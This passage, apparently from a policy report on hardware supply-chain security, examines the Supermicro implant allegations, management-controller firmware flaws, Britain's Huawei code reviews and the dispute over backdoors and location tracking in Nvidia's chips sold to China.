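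Bloomberg described an operation that reached about 30 companies. Engineers at those companies, repair shops and buyers of used servers would all have had chances to find a chip, and a researcher who found one would become famous. No one has publicly produced an altered board, which is strong evidence against a large operation but much weaker evidence against a small one, in which a few altered boards went to a single customer who kept the discovery secret.

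### The Nardello review

Supermicro commissioned an outside review soon after the first article and announced the result on 11 December 2018. Supermicro (2018) told customers by letter that an investigations firm had tested "a representative sample of our motherboards" and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The company did not name the firm or publish its report. In *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, Menn (2018) reports that a person familiar with the work told Reuters the firm was Nardello & Co, and that customers could ask for more detail. According to the same person, Nardello tested boards in current production and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals.

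The boards tested were a sensible choice, and Supermicro says they included the type shown in Bloomberg's article. But Nardello was working for Supermicro, the company under suspicion, which did not say how many boards the firm tested, who picked them, or whether any had come back from Apple's or Amazon's data centres. Testing a new board of the same model would reveal a change made to every copy, but not one made only to the boards in a single delivery.

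Supermicro described the testing as a "thorough examination and a range of functional tests". Functional tests show that a board works, but a board with an implant would presumably work too. The examination therefore mattered more, and Supermicro published no details of it.

In its October letter, Supermicro had also argued that tampering at the factory was practically impossible. It said that its employees work at the contractors' sites and compare boards with the design at every stage, and that no contractor or employee has access to the whole design. These precautions would make tampering harder, but the company was describing how the process should work. A buyer would want to know how often its checks had caught a deliberate change in a trial.

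### What a clean sample can show

Suppose Nardello had picked 300 boards at random from everything Supermicro made, and all of them were clean. If 1% of all boards were bad, each pick would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean picks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher share of bad boards would make that result even less likely. So, at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of all boards could still be bad.

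The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. If every item in a sample is clean, the highest plausible share of bad items overall is three divided by the number of items checked. For 300 boards, that is 3/300, or 1%, so a data centre with 10,000 servers could still have 100 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean boards.

The rule assumes that inspectors never miss a bad board. If they recognise only half of the bad boards they inspect, 300 inspections are worth about as much as 150 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 2%. If they look in the wrong place, a larger sample does not help. The technician who X-rayed only the power supplies of the Moscow typewriters could have examined every typewriter in the embassy that way and still found nothing.

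A random sample of a factory's output is even less useful against tampering aimed at one customer. If a factory ships 100,000 boards and an attacker has altered 30 of the 2,000 going to one company, a sample of 300 from the whole output has only about a 9% chance of including an altered board. If the company instead samples 300 from its own delivery, the chance rises to about 99%.

Customers with reason to think they are targets should therefore inspect the boards they receive rather than rely on a manufacturer's general sample. But an attacker may need to alter only one board. A random sample of 300 of the customer's 2,000 boards would have a 15% chance of including it, so the customer would have to inspect all 2,000 to be sure of checking it.

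### Ordinary flaws in management controllers

In 2018 Joyce worried that the hunt for the chips Bloomberg had reported was a distraction and that investigators were "chasing shadows". An attacker may not need an extra chip if they can take over a server's management controller, the small computer on the board that administrators use for remote control. Researchers have documented serious vulnerabilities in these controllers.

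One such flaw, listed as CVE-2024-54085 in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, affects MegaRAC SPx, management-controller software from the American company AMI. The security firm Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

On 25 June CISA (2025), the US cyber agency, added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The US vulnerability database, in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, gives users a deadline of 16 July to apply the manufacturer's fixes or, if there are none, stop using the product.

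That flaw is in AMI's software, and the CISA listing does not mention Supermicro. But in January 2025 Supermicro issued fixes for three flaws in how its own management controllers check new firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around one of the fixes (Ivanov, 2025, *Broken Trust*). They also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

The two new vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, have scores of 6.6 and 6.4. The Hacker News (2025) describes both as medium severity, while heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* rates both "high" and reports that updates are available. In September 2025, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record for CVE-2025-6198, listed no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

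Ivanov traces the original problem to a flaw in the design of the firmware check. Other researchers can test the affected versions themselves, so his claim does not depend on anonymous officials. This makes it much better evidence than anything public about the chips. Owners can also find out whether they have the affected versions and act on the result.

Censys warns that ordinary network defences offer little protection once an attacker controls a management controller. An owner should install the fixes promptly and can use attestation to help check which firmware a machine has started. But Supermicro's first fix did not fully work, so a careful buyer would also want someone outside the company to test the next one.

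## Britain's reviews of Huawei equipment

In 2010, reviewers with British security clearances began reading the source code of Huawei's equipment. Unlike the outside researchers who found flaws in Supermicro's firmware, they had the company's cooperation, and Huawei paid for the work. Their reviews have produced the fullest public record of a state inspecting a rival's equipment. They found hundreds of flaws, which British officials blamed on bad engineering and not on the Chinese state. The government still ordered Huawei's equipment out of the country's 5G networks in 2020. The official reason was that American sanctions had changed what the reviewers would have to inspect.

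### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed a major contract with Huawei in 2005. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid its costs. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), led on technical matters for the government and approved the centre's work programme. The reviewers could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment in replicas of British operators' networks.

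Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the centre in 2013 because Huawei employees were policing their own company. The committee wanted GCHQ staff to do the testing, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Security Adviser To Review Huawei Cell*. The government left the reviewers on Huawei's payroll, but in 2014 it created an Oversight Board to watch over them.

The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators such as BT and Vodafone. Members tried to reach agreement, but GCHQ had the final say. The Board reported every year to the government's national security adviser. Its members unanimously approved even the most critical reports. Because Huawei's own representatives approved them, the criticisms are harder to dismiss than accusations from a competitor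 or the US government.

Reviewers needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it. Few candidates had both the skills and a suitable background. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, the centre received 359 applications between April and December 2015, but only nine people accepted jobs, and one of them then withdrew. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff.

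Most of their evaluations covered a single product and relied heavily on automated tools. Each year they also did a few deeper studies, in which they imitated a particular operator's network and looked for weaknesses as an attacker would. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and they generally did. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time.

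### Auditing the centre's independence

Huawei paid the centre's inspectors, which gave them a conflict of interest, so the Board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same security clearance as the inspectors. They examined the centre's budget, hiring and purchasing, as well as how it chose products to test, how well Huawei cooperated and who saw the findings first.

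The auditors raised no major concerns but found some lapses. In 2019 Huawei delivered five of 30 hardware requests late, and three of the centre's reports reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. The reviewers had rated the flaws in those three reports as low-impact. In 2020 six of nine hardware requests arrived late, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2021*, though the Board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's work that year. A supplier can still obstruct an inspection by being slow, and one late software delivery in 2019 did delay a review.

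The British government and Huawei had close connections. John Suffolk helped open the centre while he was the government's chief information officer, according to Electronic Specifier's *Huawei Opens Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in the UK*. A few years later he was Huawei's global cyber security officer and sat on the panel that chose the centre's new managing director. GCHQ chaired that panel and had to agree to the shortlist, so Huawei could not make the appointment alone.

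The Board agreed that the auditors would not assess the reviewers' technical skill, the security of their building and computers, or whether the arrangement was a good idea. The NCSC assessed the reviewers' skill instead, and repeatedly called their expertise world-class. The audit is therefore good evidence that Huawei did not control the centre's budget or suppress its findings, but it did not test whether the reviewers could catch a well-hidden backdoor.

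In 2020, a "contractual matter", which the Board did not explain, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board called this freedom vital and reported that Huawei understood its position. The limit was not among the four problems that the auditors listed for that year, though it was potentially more serious.

### How the verdict changed

In 2016 the Board told the national security adviser that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, the Board could provide "only limited assurance" of this. It repeated that judgement in its *Annual Report 2019* and again in 2020.

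| Year of report | Product evaluations in the year covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | 27 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | Limited assurance, with no material progress on the faults reported in 2018 |
| 2020 | 42 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | "No overall improvement" in quality, but sustained progress on specific faults |

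When the Board declared the risks mitigated in May 2016, its reviewers had not seen all of Huawei's source code. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 it promised the full code, and it finished delivering it a year later, three months ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

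Also in 2016, the centre reported that Huawei managed its code in a disorderly way. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work showed that the problems were real and affected all its product lines. Part of the fall in confidence therefore came from better inspection rather than worse equipment. The NCSC similarly attributed a sharp rise in reported flaws in 2019 to the reviewers' growing effectiveness and to some especially badly written components.

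Officials thought they could manage the risks in the installed equipment despite the limited assurance, largely because the reviewers knew its faults so well. Operators therefore did not need to switch it off. Officials were much less confident about products that the centre had not yet examined.

### Matching the code to the installed software

Before equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must turn it into a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. Huawei built its binaries in China and supplied them to the operators, while the reviewers in Banbury read the source code. If Huawei had built a binary from different code, by mistake or on purpose, the reviewers would not have examined the software that the operators were running.

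Reviewers can rule this out by demonstrating binary equivalence, which means showing that the code they read produces the software that operators install:

1. The manufacturer hands over all the source code for a particular version of the product, along with the compilers, scripts and settings it used to build it.
2. The reviewers build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one the manufacturer released. The two need not be identical, but the reviewers must be able to explain any differences.
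4. They confirm that the operators have installed that release.

The comparison works only if building the same code twice gives the same result, and with Huawei's products it often did not. Some of the company's outdated compilers could produce different binaries from identical code. Huawei also built its software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that should have started out clean but still contained code and other leftovers from earlier builds. The reviewers could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

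The centre first attempted binary equivalence in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. By the 2018 report, after much joint work, Huawei had one product that the reviewers could build repeatably, and the Board expected the rest to follow by mid-2020. A year later, no operator had been able to install even the repeatable version of that product, because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. The NCSC now doubted whether it was worth continuing the work before Huawei redesigned its whole build process.

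Huawei then made some progress. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, and the Board again reported eight for 2020. Huawei promised to provide binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But in 2019 it was still doing this as a special project for British customers rather than as a normal part of making software, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The centre completed 42 product evaluations that year, but for most of those products it still could not show that the code it had read matched the product.

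Even a perfect match between the binaries would not have shown that the code was well written or secure, as the Board stressed. The computer scientist Ken Thompson also pointed out in 1984 that a doctored compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in a program's source code. If reviewers used the same doctored compiler as the manufacturer, both binaries would contain the backdoor and would still match.

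### Inside a 4G base station

For the 2019 report, the reviewers compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The later version was supposed to include the company's improvements.

One check concerned OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code. A product should normally contain one up-to-date copy. The earlier version of the base station software contained 70 full copies from four releases and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, programmers have to find and repair every affected copy, and with so many they are likely to miss some.

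The later version was much tidier, with six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The reviewers also counted unsafe functions. Programs constantly copy data from one part of memory to another, and a safe copying function checks that the data will fit. An unsafe one does not, so oversized data can spill into neighbouring memory and may let an attacker take control. Huawei's own coding rules prohibited unsafe functions. The reviewers looked for them in the software of a circuit board that handles traffic from outside the network, where safe coding matters most:

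| Purpose of the function | Safe uses | Unsafe uses | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | More than 5,000 | More than 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | More than 1,400 | More than 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | More than 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

These figures come from the binary. This mattered because, in some places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which could easily mislead someone reading the source code. The Board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". If so, they were presumably hiding it from Huawei's quality checks, since the rule they were evading was Huawei's own.

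### Bad engineering or a hostile state?

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor basic engineering and security practices. In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, it said it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference".

The kind of flaws the reviewers found supports this. A spy agency would want a few reliable ways in that nobody else knew about, and would have little use for hundreds of flaws that criminals and other governments could also discover. It would probably also gain little from 70 copies of an encryption library. Many of the faults could make equipment crash, which would annoy Huawei's customers and draw attention to its software.

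But the NCSC was judging only the defects the reviewers had found, and did not certify that Huawei's products contained no backdoor. Deliberate flaws are easier to hide among many accidental ones, especially if they are made to look accidental, as Crypto AG's were. GCHQ may have had intelligence about Huawei from sources other than the code, but the Board's reports do not cite any.

British officials may also have preferred an innocent explanation, because they had long argued that the country could manage the risks of using Huawei. This is only a small reason to doubt the reports, since officials who wanted to protect that policy would be unlikely to have published such damaging ones.

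Even if the flaws were accidental, they left operators exposed to what the NCSC called "a range of actors", which could include China. Most operators kept outsiders from communicating with equipment that did not need to face the public, which made the flaws harder to exploit. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain.

### A flaw withheld from Huawei

In 2019 the reviewers found a flaw of "national significance". They delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators and officials could first assess the danger and protect their networks. The Board did not say what the flaw was. It may have been one of the most serious vulnerabilities in the Board's report, which were in the equipment that connects customers to fixed-line broadband.

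Only Huawei could properly repair its software, but reporting a flaw to Huawei meant giving a company in China details of an unfixed vulnerability in Britain's networks. Even if nobody there misused the information, each additional person who knew about the flaw added to the risk. An AI company would face the same choice about whether to report a serious flaw it found in equipment from a supplier in a rival state.

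The broadband vulnerabilities forced operators to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" during 2019. Huawei patched the equipment on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off some of the product's extra layers of protection. The Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, but Huawei at first rewrote only part of it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all these vulnerabilities, and the centre had checked the new code for others.

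Another problem, which took years to fix, was that many Huawei circuit boards ran an old operating system from an outside supplier. Normal support for it would end in 2020, before the boards were due to be retired. All the programs on a board shared the same memory, so an attacker who broke into one could take over the rest. By December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix. Workers often had to visit the equipment in person, which is one reason removing a flaw from a national network can take much longer than finding it.

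### Huawei's two-billion-dollar promise

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. In late 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software development across the company. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was about the best anyone could hope for.

The Board wanted to see a plan before it gave Huawei credit for the money, which its 2019 report called "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It had already asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. In October 2018 Huawei delivered a document that was mostly a general security analysis, drawn mainly from a NIST publication. The NCSC and the operators rejected it and Huawei got another four weeks, but in the NCSC's view it made no real progress.

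A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan for the wider programme or a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones, and a product that had already gone through the programme had serious vulnerabilities. Huawei was quite good at fixing particular faults once the reviewers reported them, and in 2020 it repaired every reported vulnerability, as the Board expected. But the reviewers kept finding new faults of the same kinds, which suggested that the way Huawei wrote software had changed little.

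The NCSC made its most detailed criticisms when the programme was only in its second year, so they do not show that the programme ultimately failed. The NCSC also warned that improvements in products for Britain might not extend to products for other countries, because Huawei might be concentrating on what the reviewers would see.

### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies that need special permission to receive American technology. Huawei responded by using stockpiled parts and designing replacements for others. The reviewers began examining the modified products in late 2019, and the NCSC at first thought they could cope with the changes. In January 2020 the government still planned to keep Huawei in Britain's networks, with limits on how much Huawei equipment operators could use and where.

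On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its rules to require factories anywhere in the world to get an American licence if they used certain American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such technology, so Huawei would eventually run out of its own processors.

In its analysis, the NCSC considered what Huawei could do next:

- It could buy general-purpose processors from other companies and redesign its products around them. The NCSC did not trust Huawei to do this securely, given its record, and the United States could easily block these processors too.
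- It could work with partners to design and make chips without American technology. The NCSC called this "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The reviewers would then have to examine new and untested design tools as well as the products made with them.
- It could ignore the sanctions, which Huawei said it would not do and Britain would not have accepted.
- The United States could relax the sanctions, which seemed unlikely.

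The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely challenging and might be impossible. Much of what the reviewers had learned over ten years was about particular products and would be far less useful once Huawei rebuilt them around different chips.

The American sanctions were meant to weaken Huawei, but they also obstructed Britain's inspection of its equipment. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British business, so the new rule could stop Huawei from sending it products, designs or software. That could have left Britain knowing less about the Huawei equipment it already had. To keep the centre running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company, which took over on 1 November 2020. Huawei still owned that company indirectly.

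On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected this to delay 5G by up to two years and cost up to £2 billion, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. It had no plans to remove Huawei from older mobile networks or from existing broadband.

The change of chips is a good reason to stop buying new equipment, but a weaker reason to remove 5G equipment already installed, which still contained the old chips. The NCSC worried that future American measures might stop Huawei from repairing that equipment. American pressure on allies to exclude Huawei may also have influenced the decision. Fear of a Chinese backdoor does not explain the decision well, because the government left Huawei's equipment in the 4G networks that most people were using. The NCSC had warned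 that excluding Huawei everywhere would leave Britain dependent on too few suppliers, making its networks less secure and reliable.

### Progress towards the 2027 deadline

The 2020 announcement became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 telecoms companies. ISPreview reported that the deadline for removing existing 5G equipment was still the end of 2027. The directions contain 12 requirements on the use of Huawei's goods and services, according to *Monitoring direction under s105Z12*, a document from the British technology ministry (DSIT). In the same document, the ministry tells Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to collect information on the companies' progress.

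With about a year left, the public cannot tell whether operators are on schedule. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, in a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), whether the four big mobile networks, EE, Vodafone, O2 and Three, had met each stage of the directions. Ofcom replied that it did not hold that information. Ofcom gathers data and reports to the minister, who decides whether the companies have complied. It added that the law might allow it to refuse future requests on grounds such as national security.

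The UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* is more encouraging about telecoms security in general. Ofcom found that providers were making good progress on a national code of practice, including in how they manage old equipment. But the code covers equipment from every manufacturer, so this progress does not show how much Huawei equipment remains.

According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has also ended the Oversight Board's work, although Huawei equipment is still in use, and replaced the Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". These may well be stricter, but outsiders could judge the Board's work from detailed reports that Huawei's own executives had approved, and a ministry's internal arrangements need not produce similar reports.

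### Did the reviews work?

Supporters of the British approach can point to how much the reviewers found. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* argues that Britain may have scrutinised Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. But the reports cannot show that Huawei's competitors write better software, because the Board measured Huawei against good industry practice and no other supplier's code went through the same examination in Banbury.

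The NCSC saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign of "the model working properly". This is reasonable, but if the reviewers had found few flaws, officials could have concluded that the equipment was good, and the reviews would still have looked successful. What happened after reviewers found a flaw is a better test. The reviews did well at getting individual flaws fixed but poorly at getting Huawei to write better software.

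The reviewers also kept finding more flaws. In 2018 the number they reported rose roughly in line with the number of products they examined, and in 2019 it rose by much more. New software brings new mistakes, so the increase does not show how many older flaws they had missed, but it suggests that plenty remained. The Board did not report any trial in which officials secretly planted a flaw to see whether the reviewers would catch it. Such a trial would have been the most direct evidence of whether they could find a backdoor.

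Ten years of inspection never established that the equipment was safe, but the Board was only asked whether Britain could manage the risks. In 2019 the reviews gave operators time to defend themselves against a serious flaw that they might otherwise have learned about from an attacker. Banning Huawei in 2010 would have avoided the need for this, but operators would then have bought equipment from other manufacturers, which the reviewers in Banbury would not have checked for flaws.

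The reviews were hard to scale up. Reviewing one supplier's products in one country kept about 40 scarce specialists busy. Huawei made their job harder by supplying different software to different customers. In 2019 they had to analyse five versions of its 5G base station for just four operators. A large buyer could reduce this work by insisting on a single version and requiring binary equivalence before signing the contract.

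An AI data centre contains firmware from many manufacturers, and its owner may install a new generation of processors before reviewers have finished checking the last. The owner may also have trouble getting the source code. Huawei opened its code to British reviewers because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, but a buyer competing for scarce chips or transformers has much less power to demand the same.

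## Nvidia's chips in China

Chinese companies that buy AI processors from the American firm Nvidia depend on a seller that answers to a rival government, as British telecoms operators did with Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or turn them off from abroad. Nvidia said nobody could, and no public test has shown otherwise. But American lawmakers have been trying to make exported chips traceable, and one of them also wants chips that will not run without a licence.

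### The summons

The H20 is a processor that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and demanded supporting documents, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The CAC, as quoted by TRT World, gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was "mature". The CAC did not name the experts or describe a test.

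This is weak evidence about the H20. A proposal to add tracking to future chips does not show that current chips have it, and lawmakers would have less reason to demand a function that was already there. The experts' claim is more relevant but ambiguous, because engineers may know how to build a remote shut-off even if Nvidia did not put one in the H20.

Nvidia replied the same evening in an email to a Chinese newspaper. A spokesperson said the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody any means of remote access or control, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Days later the company published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch is a function that lets someone else disable a chip remotely.

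Nvidia was addressing both the American and Chinese governments. It released the text in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for built-in controls, which it called a gift to hackers.

Nvidia knows its own designs, so its denial is better informed than the accusation. But it would also have denied a real backdoor, and it cannot vouch for what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory. The CAC did not have to prove anything because, as Geopolitechs points out, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

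### The bills in Congress

The suspicion about remote shutdown can be traced to May 2025, when Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, told Reuters that he was planning a bill on exported chips. It would have American regulators write rules for tracking the chips. They would also write rules for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed, which to a Chinese owner would be a kill switch.

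Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would make companies such as Nvidia verify where their exported chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that location verification is appealing because the Commerce Department's export control bureau has few resources and smuggled chips pass through many companies and countries.

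The bill as drafted offers three ways to track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Inspectors could visit the buildings, companies could formally declare where their chips are, or the chips could signal their location when they come online. Only the last would need a technical function that a foreign buyer might mistake for a backdoor.

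Supporters of the technical option propose to estimate a chip's location by measuring delay. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative because network congestion also causes delay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

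In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns on AI safety, replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complained that trade associations wanted the technology proven at global scale before anyone could deploy it, which it said was impossible.

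Foster says Nvidia's own engineers were less doubtful. According to him, the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsored the bill and Nvidia did not comment, so his account alone would not be strong evidence. However, the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking location was "technically feasible to develop".

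American supporters of tracking had good reason to stress how ready the technology was, because they were trying to persuade Congress. The CAIS Action Fund argues that little needs changing because chips already transmit extensive data about their temperature and power use. A Chinese official could read that argument as an admission that the chips already send back data about their users.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Congress had taken a new interest in Nvidia after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a technology executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. One campaigner quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

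The act's chances improved later that day. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal writes that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the chips themselves might still not have to report anything.

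Foster wants to go further and require licences for operating advanced processors, with a check before a chip could connect. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he would introduce a bill to do so in the new year.

### Nvidia's location software

In 2025 Nvidia introduced the free, open-source software Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers monitor the health of their processors. It also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

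On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States. It has not given a start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's audits use the tool's records. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. So far the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, fewer than some single data centres contain.

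The announcement weakens an argument Nvidia made in August 2025. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), Nvidia contrasted hard-wired controls with optional software such as a phone's "find my phone" function, which the owner can turn off. A neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence to keep buying chips does not have that choice. The announcement does not show that the CAC was right about the H20, because customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and know it is there.

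### What China has restricted and bought

China's broadest known restriction covers data centres that receive public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

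Private companies have had more freedom. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 processors, which are much more powerful than the H20, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000.

James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. In October a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought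 Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

Faisal reports that Nvidia no longer sells the licensed H200 chips in China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. One of the bills attached to the defence package would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Huang acknowledged to senators that smuggling continues.

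### Security or industrial policy?

China had good reasons to be suspicious. The NSA had altered American network equipment on its way to foreign customers, and members of Congress were publicly calling for chips that report their location. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of the Chinese industry ministry, said that summoning a company over security concerns was normal international practice (quoted in CTILS, *Experts*, 2025).

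China also wants customers for its own chipmakers, above all Huawei, and a ban on foreign chips in subsidised data centres provides them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing let in the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

The pattern of purchases fits industrial policy better than fear of a backdoor. If Chinese officials believed that Washington could shut down Nvidia's chips, they would probably not approve large orders from the country's leading AI companies. A quota makes more sense as a way to limit the sales that Chinese manufacturers lose. Public funding is also a poor guide to how sensitive a data centre is, since a subsidised one may hold nothing secret and Alibaba's private ones hold data on a very large number of people.

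Still, governments often accept a security risk when avoiding it would cost too much. Britain, for example, left Huawei's equipment in its 4G networks. The military-linked university had more reason than most buyers to avoid a chip that Washington might track, but it bought H200s anyway. It may have planned to keep them off the internet, or it may not have taken the CAC's warning seriously.

Self-sufficiency in chips is partly a security policy for China, because the United States can cut off sales, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. That risk is public knowledge, and it explains China's behaviour better than the allegation about the H20 does.

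### When a feature looks like a backdoor

Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as something the maker knows about and the user does not, so a location check that Nvidia describes in its manual is not a backdoor. This will not reassure a Chinese buyer much, because the same mechanism can also serve a hidden purpose.

| Function | Ordinary purpose | What a distrustful buyer may fear |
|---|---|---|
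| Location check | Finding smuggled chips | American officials learn where its data centres are |
| Licence check at start-up | Stopping unauthorised use | The chips refuse to run during a crisis |
| Remote health monitoring | Replacing chips before they fail | The readings reveal how heavily it is using them, and when |
| Firmware updates | Repairing flaws | An update adds a function that earlier inspectors never saw |

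An engineer who takes the chip apart may find the mechanism but cannot learn what the government will order the chip's maker to do next year, so the buyer has to judge the seller's government as well as the product. An American official who wants only to catch smugglers has no technical way to prove that the government will never do more than that.

### What could reassure a Chinese buyer

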